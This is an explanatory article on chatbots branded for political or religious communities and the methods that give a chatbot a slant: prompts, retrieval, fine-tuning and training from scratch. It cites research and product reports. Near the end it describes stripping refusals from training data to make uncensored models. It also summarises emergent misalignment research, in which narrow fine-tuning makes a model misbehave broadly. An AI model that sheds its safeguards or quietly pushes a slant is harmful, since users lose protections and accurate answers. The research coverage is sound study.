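# Chatbots built for particular political or religious communities

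## What an ideologically branded chatbot is

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. The best-known ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose chatbots. Their makers offer them to everyone and declare no ideology for them. Since early 2023, other makers have released chatbots that they promise will answer from the standpoint of a particular community, such as conservatives or Catholics.

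GIPPR was among the earliest political chatbots. The makers of TUSK, a web browser marketed on free speech, built it on OpenAI's ChatGPT technology and named it after President Ronald Reagan, "the Gipper". According to Fox Business' *New conservative AI chatbot drops, named after President Reagan*, they promised a chatbot that "aligns with patriots and independent thinkers' point of view". TUSK's founder, Jeff Bermant, had asked ChatGPT whether elementary schools should teach children about gender identity and found the answers unacceptable, so his team spent a few months teaching its own version conservative principles. When Fox Business tried GIPPR, it called Joe Biden a figurehead for the progressive left and said it supported Donald Trump's policies. On gender identity in schools, it first said that an AI has no place commenting on such matters, but then said, "as a conservative AI",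 that they should be left to parents.

Brothers Peter and Thomas Cooney launched Acutis AI in early 2026 and market it as a Catholic chatbot. It is named after Carlo Acutis, an Italian teenager, now a saint, who used the internet to spread the faith before his death in 2006. In Catholic Standard's *As Church weighs AI's future, brothers behind Acutis AI urge Catholics to innovate*, Peter Cooney says he wants it to be as useful as ChatGPT or Claude for everyday tasks, with a "Catholic lens" in place of a secular one. To shape its responses, the brothers assembled a library that includes the Catechism, papal encyclicals and the writings of Thomas Aquinas. On Fox News, they promised families Catholic answers to any question and controls that let parents see what their children write.

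### The label and what stands behind it

A branded chatbot is one whose maker openly presents it as holding the outlook of a political or religious community. The definition depends on that presentation, regardless of who uses the chatbot. The Cooneys, for instance, hope that non-Catholics will use Acutis AI too, and expect those who keep searching for the truth to arrive at the Catholic faith.

A partisan sponsor does not by itself make a chatbot ideologically branded. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on its America.gov site to make federal information easier to find. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, and soon afterwards stopped addressing certain political questions. The administration was partisan, but the chatbot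 falls outside the definition because its stated purpose was public information. "Uncensored AI" also falls outside it, because its selling point is the absence of filters. But DCNews' *Chatbotul care răspândește teorii ale conspirației despre Europa* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found popular conservative accounts using it to spread false claims.

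Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is harder to classify, and its place among political chatbots rests more on reputation than on xAI's original description. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) promised wit, a rebellious streak and answers to "spicy questions" that other systems reject, which is more an attitude than a political position. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study from late 2025, counts Grok among the mainstream chatbots, while The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* puts it with those "positioned as conservative".

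A phrase such as "conservative chatbot" or "Catholic AI" can refer to what the maker claims, how the maker built the system, or how the system answers when an outsider measures it. A chatbot can fit the label in one of these senses but not another. Truth Search, the chatbot of the conservative social network Truth Social, runs on Perplexity, a commercial answer engine. Brookings found that it cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, and showed little sign of any deeper adjustment. Brookings then gave it two political orientation tests, which place the taker on a left-right or similar scale, and its answers were left of centre on both. Brookings calls such tests an imperfect measure, but the result is enough to show that a conservative brand and conservative citations do not guarantee conservative answers.

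A religious chatbot can also fall short of how it is described. Magisterium AI, from a company called Longbeard, answers questions about Catholic teaching. Fr. Philip Larrey, the chair of its product advisory board, said in Religion News Service's *Artificial intelligence program poised to shake up Catholic education, doctrine* that it used only official Church documents and was "never going to give you a wrong or false answer". In a later National Catholic Reporter commentary, a critic described asking it three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. It presented a contested view as settled doctrine and cited two articles from a conservative academic journal, which are not official documents. This was one critic's test on one disputed topic, and the same critic found its answers on COVID-19 vaccination and homosexuality to be plain Catholic teaching, but the women deacons example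 is still evidence against Larrey's claim.

### How makers put one together

These chatbots are built on a large language model, a program that predicts what comes next in a text using internal numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. The first and most expensive round of training uses an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and produces a base model, which only continues whatever text it receives. AI companies then train the base model further to hold a conversation, follow instructions and decline some requests. Small makers can rarely afford any of this, so they start with a model someone else has trained.

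From there it has three main tools. The first, fine-tuning, is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the model's parameters. It is cheap because the model keeps its general command of language. The researcher David Rozado spent less than $300 on computing to turn an OpenAI model into one he called RightWingGPT (Rozado, 2023, *Danger in the Machine*). The second, a system prompt, is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user writes anything, for example to answer as a faithful Catholic would. It doesn't change the parameters, and the operator can rewrite it in a minute.

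Retrieval means looking up passages in a chosen library and having the model answer from them. The app-store description of Magisterium AI advertises a "vector database" of more than 28,000 Church documents. Such a database stores each passage as a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. Software converts the user's question into numbers too, finds the passages that match most closely and passes them to the model with the question. The model then writes a reply with citations. Kairos, a Christian chatbot for Iranians, uses a wide range of Christian material, including 7,000 articles from its own ministry's Persian-language library, and also has human moderators, according to Christian Today's *New AI tool makes it easier for Iranians to access the Gospel*. Retrieval determines which passages the model receives, but the wording, the emphasis and anything the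 passages leave open still depend on the underlying model.

Makers and journalists use "trained" for all of these methods. Forbes Croatia's *Ovaj startup razvija katoličku verziju ChatGPT-a* describes Magisterium AI as trained on more than 32,000 Church texts, but also reports that it uses existing Gemini and GPT models. Together with the app's own description, this suggests that it uses retrieval. A maker's claim that a model was "trained on" scripture or conservative thought is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone changed the model's parameters.

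It also matters who controls the underlying model. A chatbot that runs on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models is subject to the supplier's terms and any changes the supplier makes. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can run and fine-tune a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI?*, observes that people with different conceptions of the good use essentially the same techniques.

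### Four kinds

Researchers build demonstration models to show that a political slant is possible, rather than to win users. The best-known case is RightWingGPT, from which Rozado concluded that AI systems should mostly stay neutral on questions of value. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political ideologies* (2024) explains how researchers there fine-tuned models in both directions, using posts from Truth Social for the right and political discussion on Reddit for the left. Humboldt University of Berlin's *OpinionGPT* lets visitors question a model tuned separately on texts by left-leaning people, right-leaning people, men, women and several other groups, for a total of eleven "biases". These projects provide evidence about how to give a chatbot a slant, but not about whether people want one.

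Commercial political chatbots are made to attract users. Examples include GIPPR, Truth Search and Arya, from the social network Gab. These examples lean heavily to the right, which fits how their makers present them, as an answer to what they see as a progressive slant in ChatGPT and its rivals.

Faith-based chatbots range from reference tools to devotional companions. Their makers have to decide how broad a community to speak for. Gloo, a Christian technology company, wants each denomination or church to build its own version based on its own theology. By contrast, the developer of a chatbot called Dominion told Baptist News Global that it gives priority to beliefs all Christians affirm over disputes about infant baptism or female pastors, and ranks nearly all politics lower still. Makers of political chatbots face the same choice. Bermant placed GIPPR on the centre-right while conceding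 that conservatives disagree among themselves. The two categories overlap, and Baptist News Global lists Arya among products that blend theology with right-wing ideology.

A person or group can make a partisan fine-tune without a company by downloading an open-weight model, training it on partisan text and posting the result for others to run. OpinionGPT, built on Meta's open-weight Llama 2, uses the same technique for research. The maker of a partisan fine-tune instead wants people to use it for its slant, and there may be no operator accountable for it after its release.

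All four differ from a general-purpose chatbot that adapts to each user without saying so. Such a chatbot can pick up hints of a person's views from how they word a question, or from earlier conversations, and lean towards those views. In an opinion article for Christian Daily International, *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, Dennis Petri claims that AI systems are designed to affirm a user's existing bias, liberal or conservative, though the distinction doesn't require a claim that strong. The maker of a branded chatbot picks its slant and announces it, so in principle a progressive and a conservative who ask GIPPR about Biden get the same reply. When a chatbot adapts silently, the slant comes from the user and varies from person to person. Either kind can leave someone with a value-matched chatbot, one whose outlook fits their own, but only the branded product lets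 them choose it knowingly.

### Timeline

- February 2023: Rozado presents RightWingGPT, in a text that Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes.
- 2023, within months of ChatGPT's debut: the makers of the TUSK browser release GIPPR.
- August 2023: Magisterium AI, new that year, already has users in 125 countries, Religion News Service reports.
- November 2023: xAI announces Grok.
- By September 2024: Arya is the default chatbot on Gab's AI platform, according to Dataconomy's *What is Gab AI and how to chat without filters* (2024).
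- January 2025: Gloo buys Faith Assistant, a chatbot for churches and ministries, as reported in WORLD's *Christian tech company purchases ministry-focused AI chatbot*.
- By August 2025: Gloo opens an early test version of its own Gloo AI Chat.
- By late 2025: Truth Social offers Truth Search.
- Early 2026: the Cooney brothers launch Acutis AI.
- June 2026: Longbeard's founder announces Ephrem, a personal spiritual companion due in 2027, according to ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026).
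- June 2026: the Reformed Church of the canton of Zurich launches "Sharing Jesus", which runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, as the Swiss notice *Reformierte Kirche Zürich* reports.
- November 2026: Jesus Interactive, an avatar with answers from the King James Bible and commentaries, reaches Google's app store, according to Rabey (2026), in *New Jesus avatar joins AI-powered religious app boom*.

### What is in dispute

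It is disputed whether these products differ in their values from one another and from the general-purpose chatbots their makers criticise. In December 2026 Vice President JD Vance said that the creators of nearly every powerful model are secular and progressive and will embed their worldview in its answers. The New Republic's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, an opinion piece, replies that there is no evidence of companies secretly inserting their politics. These claims may not conflict, because a model may lean politically without anyone having intended it. Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests in January 2023, and 14 classified its answers as left-leaning. He listed the training text, the people who rate answers, and deliberate design as possible causes. Measurements of the alternative chatbots conflict. Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots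 that Brookings tested in late 2025, but The Decoder reports that it leaned left more often than not in a Washington Post test the following June.

It is also unclear who wants such a chatbot. Acutis AI had about 5,000 users some months after its launch. Longbeard's founder claims that Magisterium AI has reached millions of people in 190 countries, but the claim does not include how many came back. Rabey cites a count of 70 million questions about religion put to ChatGPT every week. Many people evidently take religious questions to a chatbot with no religious brand, whether because they prefer it or because they already have it open.

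People disagree most sharply about how these chatbots affect discussion between groups. Rozado predicted in 2023 that politically slanted systems would attract people who want their views confirmed, drive others towards alternatives closer to their own views, and so deepen polarization. Some people who work with faith-based chatbots expect them to open conversations. Fr. David Nazar, rector of an institute in Rome that is adding its archives to Magisterium AI, told Religion News Service that such tools could help reconcile churches by showing where ancient councils had misunderstood one another. In Zurich, the organisers of "Sharing Jesus" focus on what participants tell each other about their experience with the chatbot, and its project leader insists that any conversation AI starts must continue beyond it.

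## How a chatbot is given a political or religious outlook

Developers can give a chatbot a community's outlook in five main ways, from least to most expensive: writing a system prompt, restricting the chatbot to approved sources, giving it a library to search, fine-tuning an existing model, and training a new model from scratch. The more expensive methods change more of the model, but that does not make the result more faithful to the community. Developers can also combine these methods.

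| Method | What it changes | What it leaves alone | Main cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The instructions that accompany every question | The parameters | Writing time | The tone changes more than the views |
| Approved sources | Which websites the chatbot searches and cites | The parameters, and answers that need no search | A setting in a search service | Partisan citations sit beside the model's usual opinions |
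| Retrieval from a library | The passages the model receives | The parameters, and how the model interprets the passages | Collecting and ranking documents | The search picks a poor passage, or the model adds its own errors |
| Fine-tuning | The parameters, and so potentially every answer | Most of the model's knowledge and fluency | Preparing examples, plus modest computing | The slant spreads to topics the maker never had in mind |
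| Training from the start | Everything | Nothing | Months of work and millions of dollars | The community has too little text |

### System prompts

A system prompt becomes part of the text that a language model continues. If the prompt describes a devout Catholic or a free-market economist, the model becomes more likely to answer as that person would. The outlook disappears as soon as the operator deletes the prompt. Apart from writing the prompt, the only expense is the computing needed to process it again with every question.

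Even a short description in a prompt can have a large effect on a chatbot's answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested prompts with a brief biography of a liberal or a conservative. In open-weight models, the two kinds of biography moved answers in opposite directions. Depending on the model, the biography's ideology accounted for 12% to 37% of the variation that other factors left unexplained, while no other personal detail accounted for more than 2%. But a model's multiple-choice and written answers fell on the same political side in only about 71% of matched cases, so a maker who tests a prompt with multiple-choice questions can't be sure what the chatbot will write in conversation.

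Some political outlooks are easier to produce by prompting than others. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models explicit political personas and then the Political Compass Test, which scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian. Right-authoritarian personas moved every model toward the right and toward authoritarianism. Left-libertarian personas made every model more libertarian, but while all the models with at least 70 billion parameters also moved left on economics, some smaller ones did not. A progressive group that builds on a small model may therefore find prompting less effective than a conservative group would.

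A maker can strengthen a prompt by including sample answers. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat compared this technique with fine-tuning in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). They wrote 200 questions about economics with right-leaning answers and another set with left-leaning answers. They either put five of the examples into a system prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or fine-tuned the model on the whole set. GPT-4.1 also scored the replies, from 0 (right) to 1 (left). On new economics questions, the unmodified model scored 0.54. The right-leaning answers lowered the score to 0.32 with five examples in the prompt and 0.31 with fine-tuning. The left-leaning answers raised it to 0.76 with five examples and 0.80 with fine-tuning.

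The two methods had different effects on other subjects, at least when the material leaned right. Right-leaning economics examples in the prompt moved answers about criminal justice slightly to the left, by 0.11, while fine-tuning on the same material moved them 0.31 to the right. When the researchers replaced the examples with a description of a market-minded economist, the tone changed strongly but the underlying views shifted less coherently. So a chatbot maker whose prompt covers abortion and school prayer may get the answers it wants on those subjects but the underlying model's usual answers on prisons.

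### Approved sources

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and an operator can limit that search to chosen outlets. This takes little more than a change of settings, and the chatbot stays current because the outlets keep publishing. The model still selects what to use from the articles, and it can answer a general moral question without using any of them.

This may help explain why Truth Search scored left of centre on political orientation tests even though it cited only conservative outlets. Most questions on these tests ask for a judgement, such as whether taxes are too high. The model can make such judgements without consulting news sites, so restricting which sites it uses has little effect on its answers.

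### Retrieval from a chosen library

With retrieval, the maker chooses the individual texts rather than the outlets. The computing is cheap, but someone has to find, digitise and sort the documents. Religion News Service reports that Longbeard, the company behind Magisterium AI, has a separate project called Alexandria to digitise the Church's historical collections.

Magisterium AI's library has grown quickly and become more varied. At its launch in 2023, the chatbot drew only on official Church documents, according to Religion News Service. By April 2024 it drew on more than 5,700 documents of Church teaching and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy, according to *Catholic chat bot*, from the US bishops' conference (USCCB). In 2025 Brasch, in *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?*, put the total at 27,000 documents and called them the model's only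 sources. That can't be literally true, because the chatbot runs on Gemini and GPT models, which also draw on their own training.

A papal encyclical has more authority than a theologian's book, so a library that holds both needs a way to rank them. Searching by closeness of meaning doesn't provide one, because a medieval treatise may match a question as well as the decree that superseded it. Fr. Ang, whose remarks appear in China Christian Daily's *Magisterium AI vs Large Language Models* (2025), compared Magisterium AI with the Index Thomisticus, a computerised index to Aquinas, and noted that AI could find discussions of a concept even where the exact word doesn't appear. But he also listed filtering documents, and ranking sources by date and authority, among the challenges it faced.

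A Japanese project separates the source from the commentary more sharply. Researchers at Kyoto University and the company Teraverse built the Protestant Catechism-Bot, which answers in two stages. According to Kyoto University's *Development of Christian AI*, it first answers with the most relevant text from the New Testament, Martin Luther's Small Catechism or the Reformed Westminster Shorter Catechism of the 1640s. ChatGPT then adds an interpretation or further explanation. A catechism suits this design because it already consists of questions and answers.

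The method came from the same group's Buddhist chatbots. Their first BuddhaBot, in 2021, was non-generative, meaning it didn't compose new text. BuddhaBot-Plus added ChatGPT's commentary in 2023 to make the answers more detailed and natural. This introduced the risk of hallucinations, statements that a model makes up. Kyoto University warns that the Catechism-Bot's explanations may contain hallucinations, but the two-stage layout lets users distinguish the catechism from ChatGPT's additions.

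Even so, the team's wording and the software's selection of passages both affect the theology of an answer before ChatGPT adds anything. The team rewrote the catechisms in simple Japanese for readers with no background in Christianity, and it is setting up a system for several Christian scholars to cross-check the data. Luther's catechism teaches that the bread and wine of communion are Christ's true body and blood, while the Westminster catechism teaches that believers receive them by faith, not bodily. A question about communion will get a Lutheran or a Reformed answer depending on which text the software ranks as more relevant.

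### Fine-tuning and Rozado's three models

To fine-tune a model, the maker prepares questions paired with the answers it wants. Software then adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. After enough examples, the model gives similar answers to questions that were not in the set. The slant doesn't depend on an instruction, so a user can't remove it by asking the chatbot to ignore its instructions.

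David Rozado's RightWingGPT shows how little it takes to give a chatbot a political outlook. In early 2023 he started with Davinci, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. In a post quoted by Marginal Revolution, he said it had a very recent common ancestor with ChatGPT. He defined "right-wing" as support for the traditional family, Christian values, low taxes, free markets, patriotism and military intervention abroad, along with a willingness to give up some civil liberties for protection from crime and terrorism. A libertarian would reject at least the military intervention and the loss of civil liberties, so RightWingGPT represents one of several versions of conservatism.

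He next assembled the examples by hand. They included 354 right-leaning answers to questions from political orientation tests, and a set of longer answers that drew partly on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell, Milton Friedman and Roger Scruton. His February 2023 post, as quoted in an online discussion called *The Crazy Years*, gives the number of longer answers as 489, but his brief for the Manhattan Institute a month later gives it as 224. Both accounts give the same number of test answers and the same cost.

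Another OpenAI model then reworded the questions and answers, which expanded the set to 5,282 pairs, or about six versions of each original, according to the February post. This variety makes the finished model more likely to take the same position however someone phrases the question. Rozado then fine-tuned Davinci and gave it political orientation tests that he had kept out of the training set, so that it couldn't score well by repeating answers it had already seen. Computing for all his trials, training and testing cost less than $300. That figure excludes his own time and public hosting, and he could not afford the hosting.

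In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) repeated the exercise with a newer OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, and aimed at three positions instead of one. He chose publications for the left and right versions using ratings by AllSides, which classifies news outlets by political leaning. For DepolarizingGPT, which he designed to integrate left and right perspectives, he drew on a think tank and one book. The sizes below are in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes.

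| Model | Publications and organisations | Books | Size of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | Outlets such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker* | Excerpts from writers such as Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 snippets, 7.6 million tokens |
| RightWingGPT | Outlets such as *National Review* and *The American Conservative* | Excerpts from writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 snippets, 6.8 million tokens |
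| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution | Steve McIntosh's *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 snippets, 17.1 million tokens |

Each model went through its training set twice. From the New World gives OpenAI's price for fine-tuning the base model as $8 per million tokens. If OpenAI charged for both passes, the final training runs would have cost roughly $120 for LeftWingGPT, $110 for RightWingGPT and $270 for DepolarizingGPT. All three scored near their targets on the tests.

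Rozado also had gpt-3.5-turbo write extra left-leaning, right-leaning or depolarizing answers for the training sets. This saves a lot of work, but RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT therefore partly reproduce an OpenAI model's imitation of conservative and progressive views. A community that wants a chatbot to express its own views has reason to ask how many of the training examples its members wrote.

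### PoliTune

*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024), a Brown University project, automated even more of the work and used open-weight models, which can be used without a supplier's permission. It used Llama3-70B, a large model from Meta, to discard posts from Truth Social (for the right) and Reddit (for the left) that were low in quality or didn't fit the intended ideology. For each remaining post, the model wrote an instruction that the post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning instruction-and-reply pairs.

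The raw posts were often badly argued and inconsistent in style, so the researchers had Llama3-70B write two new answers to each instruction, one that fitted the ideology and one that opposed it. The researchers made 2,800 such sets for the right and 2,300 for the left. They used these sets for direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes the answer that fits the ideology more probable relative to the opposing one, using the original model as the baseline.

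To save computing, the team trained small additions to two smaller models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and left the original parameters unchanged. Llama3-8B, for example, contains tables of nearly 17 million numbers each. With the team's settings, the addition to such a table has about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Sherief Reda, the Brown engineering professor who co-led the work, told Brown University that the team wanted to see whether someone could do this in about a day on a laptop. The paper's experiments ran on a single NVIDIA A40, a data-centre processor still within reach of a small organisation.

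At intervals during training, the researchers asked each model for its opinion of the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and about its own ideology. GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). The researchers also gave the models the Political Compass Test. Both measures moved in the intended direction. Training on plain posts without matching instructions barely changed the models' slant, so a maker can't give a model a community's outlook just by training it on the community's writing.

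The sample answers look worse than the scores. The Mistral model tuned on Reddit posts to lean left described itself as a libertarian and ended its reply with the stray words "can't afford it". The right-leaning version called public education "a joke". Training on answers written by Llama3-70B produced longer and more orderly replies. But in one training example, about how to make sure that sources are credible, the approved right-leaning answer named the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected answer recommended cross-checking several reputable outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. Training on this pair pushes a model both towards conservative sources and away from cross-checking, although conservatism does not require rejecting cross-checking. Agiza and colleagues did not measure whether the tuned models became less accurate.

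### When the slant spreads

The PoliTune team set out to change a model's political opinions in general. Graham and colleagues found that much narrower training can have the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers about economics that were factually defensible, written in dry academic prose, and able to pass content moderation. The model's answers on criminal justice, the environment, health and seven other subjects also shifted, by an average of 0.19 to the right with the right-leaning training set and 0.17 to the left with the left-leaning one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its answers about hobbies and games barely changed.

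Some of the answers were extreme. When the researchers asked the right-trained model what it thought about Black people, it attributed remaining disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences rather than discrimination. When they asked the left-trained model to make the best case for violent revolution, it argued that redistributing power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it. The researchers also wrote 85 prompts to draw out hard-right views and 85 to draw out hard-left ones, and scored how extreme the replies were from 0 to 1. On the hard-right prompts, right-wing training raised the score from 0.09 to 0.28. On the hard-left prompts, left-wing training raised it from 0.11 to 0.37, but right-wing training also raised it, to 0.31. The training therefore seems to have made the model more prone to extreme answers in general, as well as shifting its politics.

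Fine-tuning can give a chatbot a political slant that its maker did not intend. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a model on just 50 workplace questions with polished human-resources answers that explained individual problems in structural terms. The model shifted left about 90% as far as the one trained on the left-leaning economics set. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the shift in the left-trained model, while the right-trained model still shifted significantly in only 2 of 10 subjects.

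These are workshop results, and most of the scores came from GPT-4.1 itself, which may have political leanings of its own. The researchers partly addressed this by making the models choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions, which required no judge. The right-trained model chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time, and the left-trained model 84%. The effect was much smaller when they repeated the training on Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. Gemma's judged answers moved further to the right after training on the supposedly balanced economics set than after training on the right-wing set. The difference between left- and right-trained models looks real, but its size depends heavily on the model and the measure.

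Fine-tuning can also shift a model's politics in directions that are hard to predict. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, used fewer than 100 examples each to train one copy of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B to favour teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states. He expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Instead, the two gave similar answers, and both supported gun rights and abortion more than the original model did. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to voice opinions, or made them less coherent. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that even fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, such as summarising and classifying text, changed political test scores, and that the size of the change depended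 on the prompt.

Narrow training can also affect a model's behaviour outside politics. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, starts to behave badly on unrelated tasks. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The model's apparently rapid return to good behaviour after corrective training largely vanished once they controlled for the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight open-weight models and thirteen training sets, reports that two models can misbehave at the same overall rate but in entirely different ways.

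These experiments give a church reason to be careful, although none of them used religious teaching. Fine-tuning a model on a few hundred answers about marriage might also change its answers about immigration or medicine, and the church would not notice if it checked only the marriage answers.

### Training a model from the start

A maker who wants no trace of another company's values could train a new model entirely on approved text. Reda says that training a large language model takes months of work and millions of dollars. Agiza and colleagues consider this approach too expensive for large models, though they note that earlier researchers trained smaller ones on partisan text.

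Besides the expense, a shortage of text makes it hard to train a model from scratch on a community's own writings. If the 27,000 documents in Magisterium AI's library averaged 10,000 words each, they would total 270 million words, while today's large models train on trillions. A model trained only on that library could answer many questions about theology but very few about car repairs or spreadsheets. To fill the gap, its maker would have to add general text from the internet, which would bring in many of the values the project was meant to avoid.

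It is also unclear how much of a chatbot's outlook comes from that first round of training. Rozado gave his political tests to five base models, which had no later training, and they scored near the centre. Their scores were close to what random answers would produce, and many of the replies were incoherent, so he treats the result as inconclusive. If most of the political lean comes from later training, a community that pays for a new base model would do little to change it. Longbeard plans a specialised Catholic model, Ephrem, which could be a new base model or a fine-tuned version of an existing one.

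### One question, three methods

An invented example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a Catholic publisher tries three of them separately on the same general-purpose model and asks each version, "Is it ever right for the state to execute a murderer?" The question is a hard test because Catholic teaching on it has changed. Aquinas defended execution for the sake of the common good, earlier editions of the Catechism allowed it in extreme cases, and in 2018 Pope Francis revised the Catechism to call it inadmissible. The unmodified model might summarise the arguments on both sides and decline to choose.

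A model whose system prompt tells it to answer as a faithful Catholic might write, "As Catholics, we believe that every life has dignity, even the life of someone who has done terrible harm. The Church today opposes the death penalty." This is correct, but it comes from what the model learned about Catholicism in its general training, and the user has no source to check. If the user replies that Aquinas disagreed, the model may start to hedge.

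A chatbot that uses retrieval might answer, "The Catechism, in paragraph 2267, calls the death penalty inadmissible because it attacks the dignity of the person." The user can look that up. But if the search ranks Aquinas above the Catechism, the chatbot might write, "According to Aquinas, the state may lawfully execute a dangerous offender to protect the common good." That citation would also be genuine, but it would mislead the user about what the Church teaches now.

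For fine-tuning, the publisher's editors might write 200 answers about the protection of human life. Asked whether the death penalty is acceptable, the model could reply, "No. The state can protect people without killing, and no crime cancels a person's dignity." It would probably give much the same reply however the user worded the question, without being told to answer as a Catholic or citing anything. If the editors had preferred Aquinas's view, it would say yes just as firmly. The fine-tuning might also change its answers about prison sentences and policing, which the editors would discover only by testing it on those topics.

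## The case for politically branded chatbots

The makers of political chatbots rarely set out their reasoning in one place, but their public statements add up to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. General-purpose chatbots carry the politics of the people who build them.
2. Those people hide the slant by presenting their chatbots as neutral.
3. A slant that a maker announces is more honest than one it hides.
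4. So people whose views the big companies leave out should build chatbots of their own.

Andrew Torba, the founder of the far-right social network Gab, stated the first premise of this case in a blog post that the technology magazine WIRED quoted in February 2024. "Every AI chatbot carries the bias of its creators", he wrote, and he described those creators as mostly "leftists at Big Tech".

In 2023, critics who called ChatGPT politically biased usually cited pairs of requests that differed only in a name. The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* describes several. In screenshots users posted online, ChatGPT wrote a poem praising Joe Biden but refused to write one praising Donald Trump. It also reportedly agreed to celebrate Fidel Castro in a song but not Senator Ted Cruz. Comparing pairs is a sound method, but critics picked these examples, so they don't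 show how often ChatGPT treated the two sides differently. Better evidence has appeared since. For example, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT's model answered nearly every question with only left-leaning arguments.

A political lean in a chatbot's answers doesn't prove that its builders put it there. In a statement quoted by The New Republic, Meta conceded in April 2025 that all the leading models had historically leaned left on disputed topics, but blamed the text available on the internet. Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs Unanimous AI, told The Daily Beast that the training text favours present-day culture over older views because fewer digital documents exist from the past. The New Republic also notes that OpenAI's president gave $12.5 million to Trump's super PAC, which suggests that the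 builders are not uniformly left-wing. But the argument works almost as well if its first premise is only that general-purpose chatbots lean left, whatever the reason, because a conservative who dislikes the answers has the same motive to look elsewhere.

The second premise is about concealment. In Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots are being weaponized with left-wing media bias*, David Bozell, president of the right-leaning Media Research Center, says that Silicon Valley's products "can no longer be considered neutral". One of his centre's weaker examples is that ChatGPT denied in January 2026 that anyone had assassinated the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. A model whose training text ended before Kirk's death would make that mistake whatever its politics. The article also gives a more relevant example, though it covers only one question about one candidate. When asked for the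 latest news about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, Gemini listed four favourable developments and then referred vaguely to scrutiny of his "past online footprint", which included crude posts on Reddit.

Meta's statement shows that companies have disclosed some things, but users don't see such statements in the chat window. The New Republic describes a California Democrat who uploaded his ballot to Claude, asked which candidates fitted his values, and finished in half an hour. He had no label to tell him which way the chatbot leaned, if it leaned at all. GIPPR's answers included a label: its opinions of both Biden and Trump began with "As a right conservative AI". People make much the same case for openly partisan magazines, whose readers can allow for the bias in what they read.

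Thalen reports in *‘Based AI’* that Torba called on fellow Christians to enter the "AI arms race" and start building "a based AI". "Based" is internet slang for being unashamed of unfashionable opinions. Jeff Bermant, GIPPR's creator, told Fox Business that "cancel culture" now included AI, and that conservatives should be able to enjoy the technology without being shamed for their beliefs. Vice President Vance accepts the first premise but wants Congress to pass protections for free speech, which would bind the existing companies instead of adding rivals to them.

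### A model for every group

Some people who build open-weight models make a broader claim. In *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin and Samantha models, argues that "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model", and names Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. He agrees with Torba that ChatGPT has a liberal bias, but his argument would apply even if ChatGPT were perfectly centrist. He says there is no single correct "alignment", his word for the training that makes a model refuse some requests and favour some answers, and that even if there were, there would be no particular reason to think it was OpenAI's version.

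He also argues from ownership, saying that his toaster toasts when he wants it to, so a model on his own computer should answer when he asks it something. He makes an exception for chatbots that anyone can open on the web. There, he calls OpenAI's alignment "pretty good" and thinks the system is right to resist requests for bomb-making instructions.

Developers of open-weight chatbots often fine-tuned them on answers collected from ChatGPT, and so copied its refusals along with its helpfulness. In one example from the training data for a model called WizardLM, a user imagines being a spy and asks for help hiding the words "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations. The sample answer refuses on the grounds that espionage is illegal and unethical. Hartford ran a script that deleted as many refusals and biased answers as it could find, then trained a base model, Meta's LLaMA, on the remaining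 data using the original procedure.

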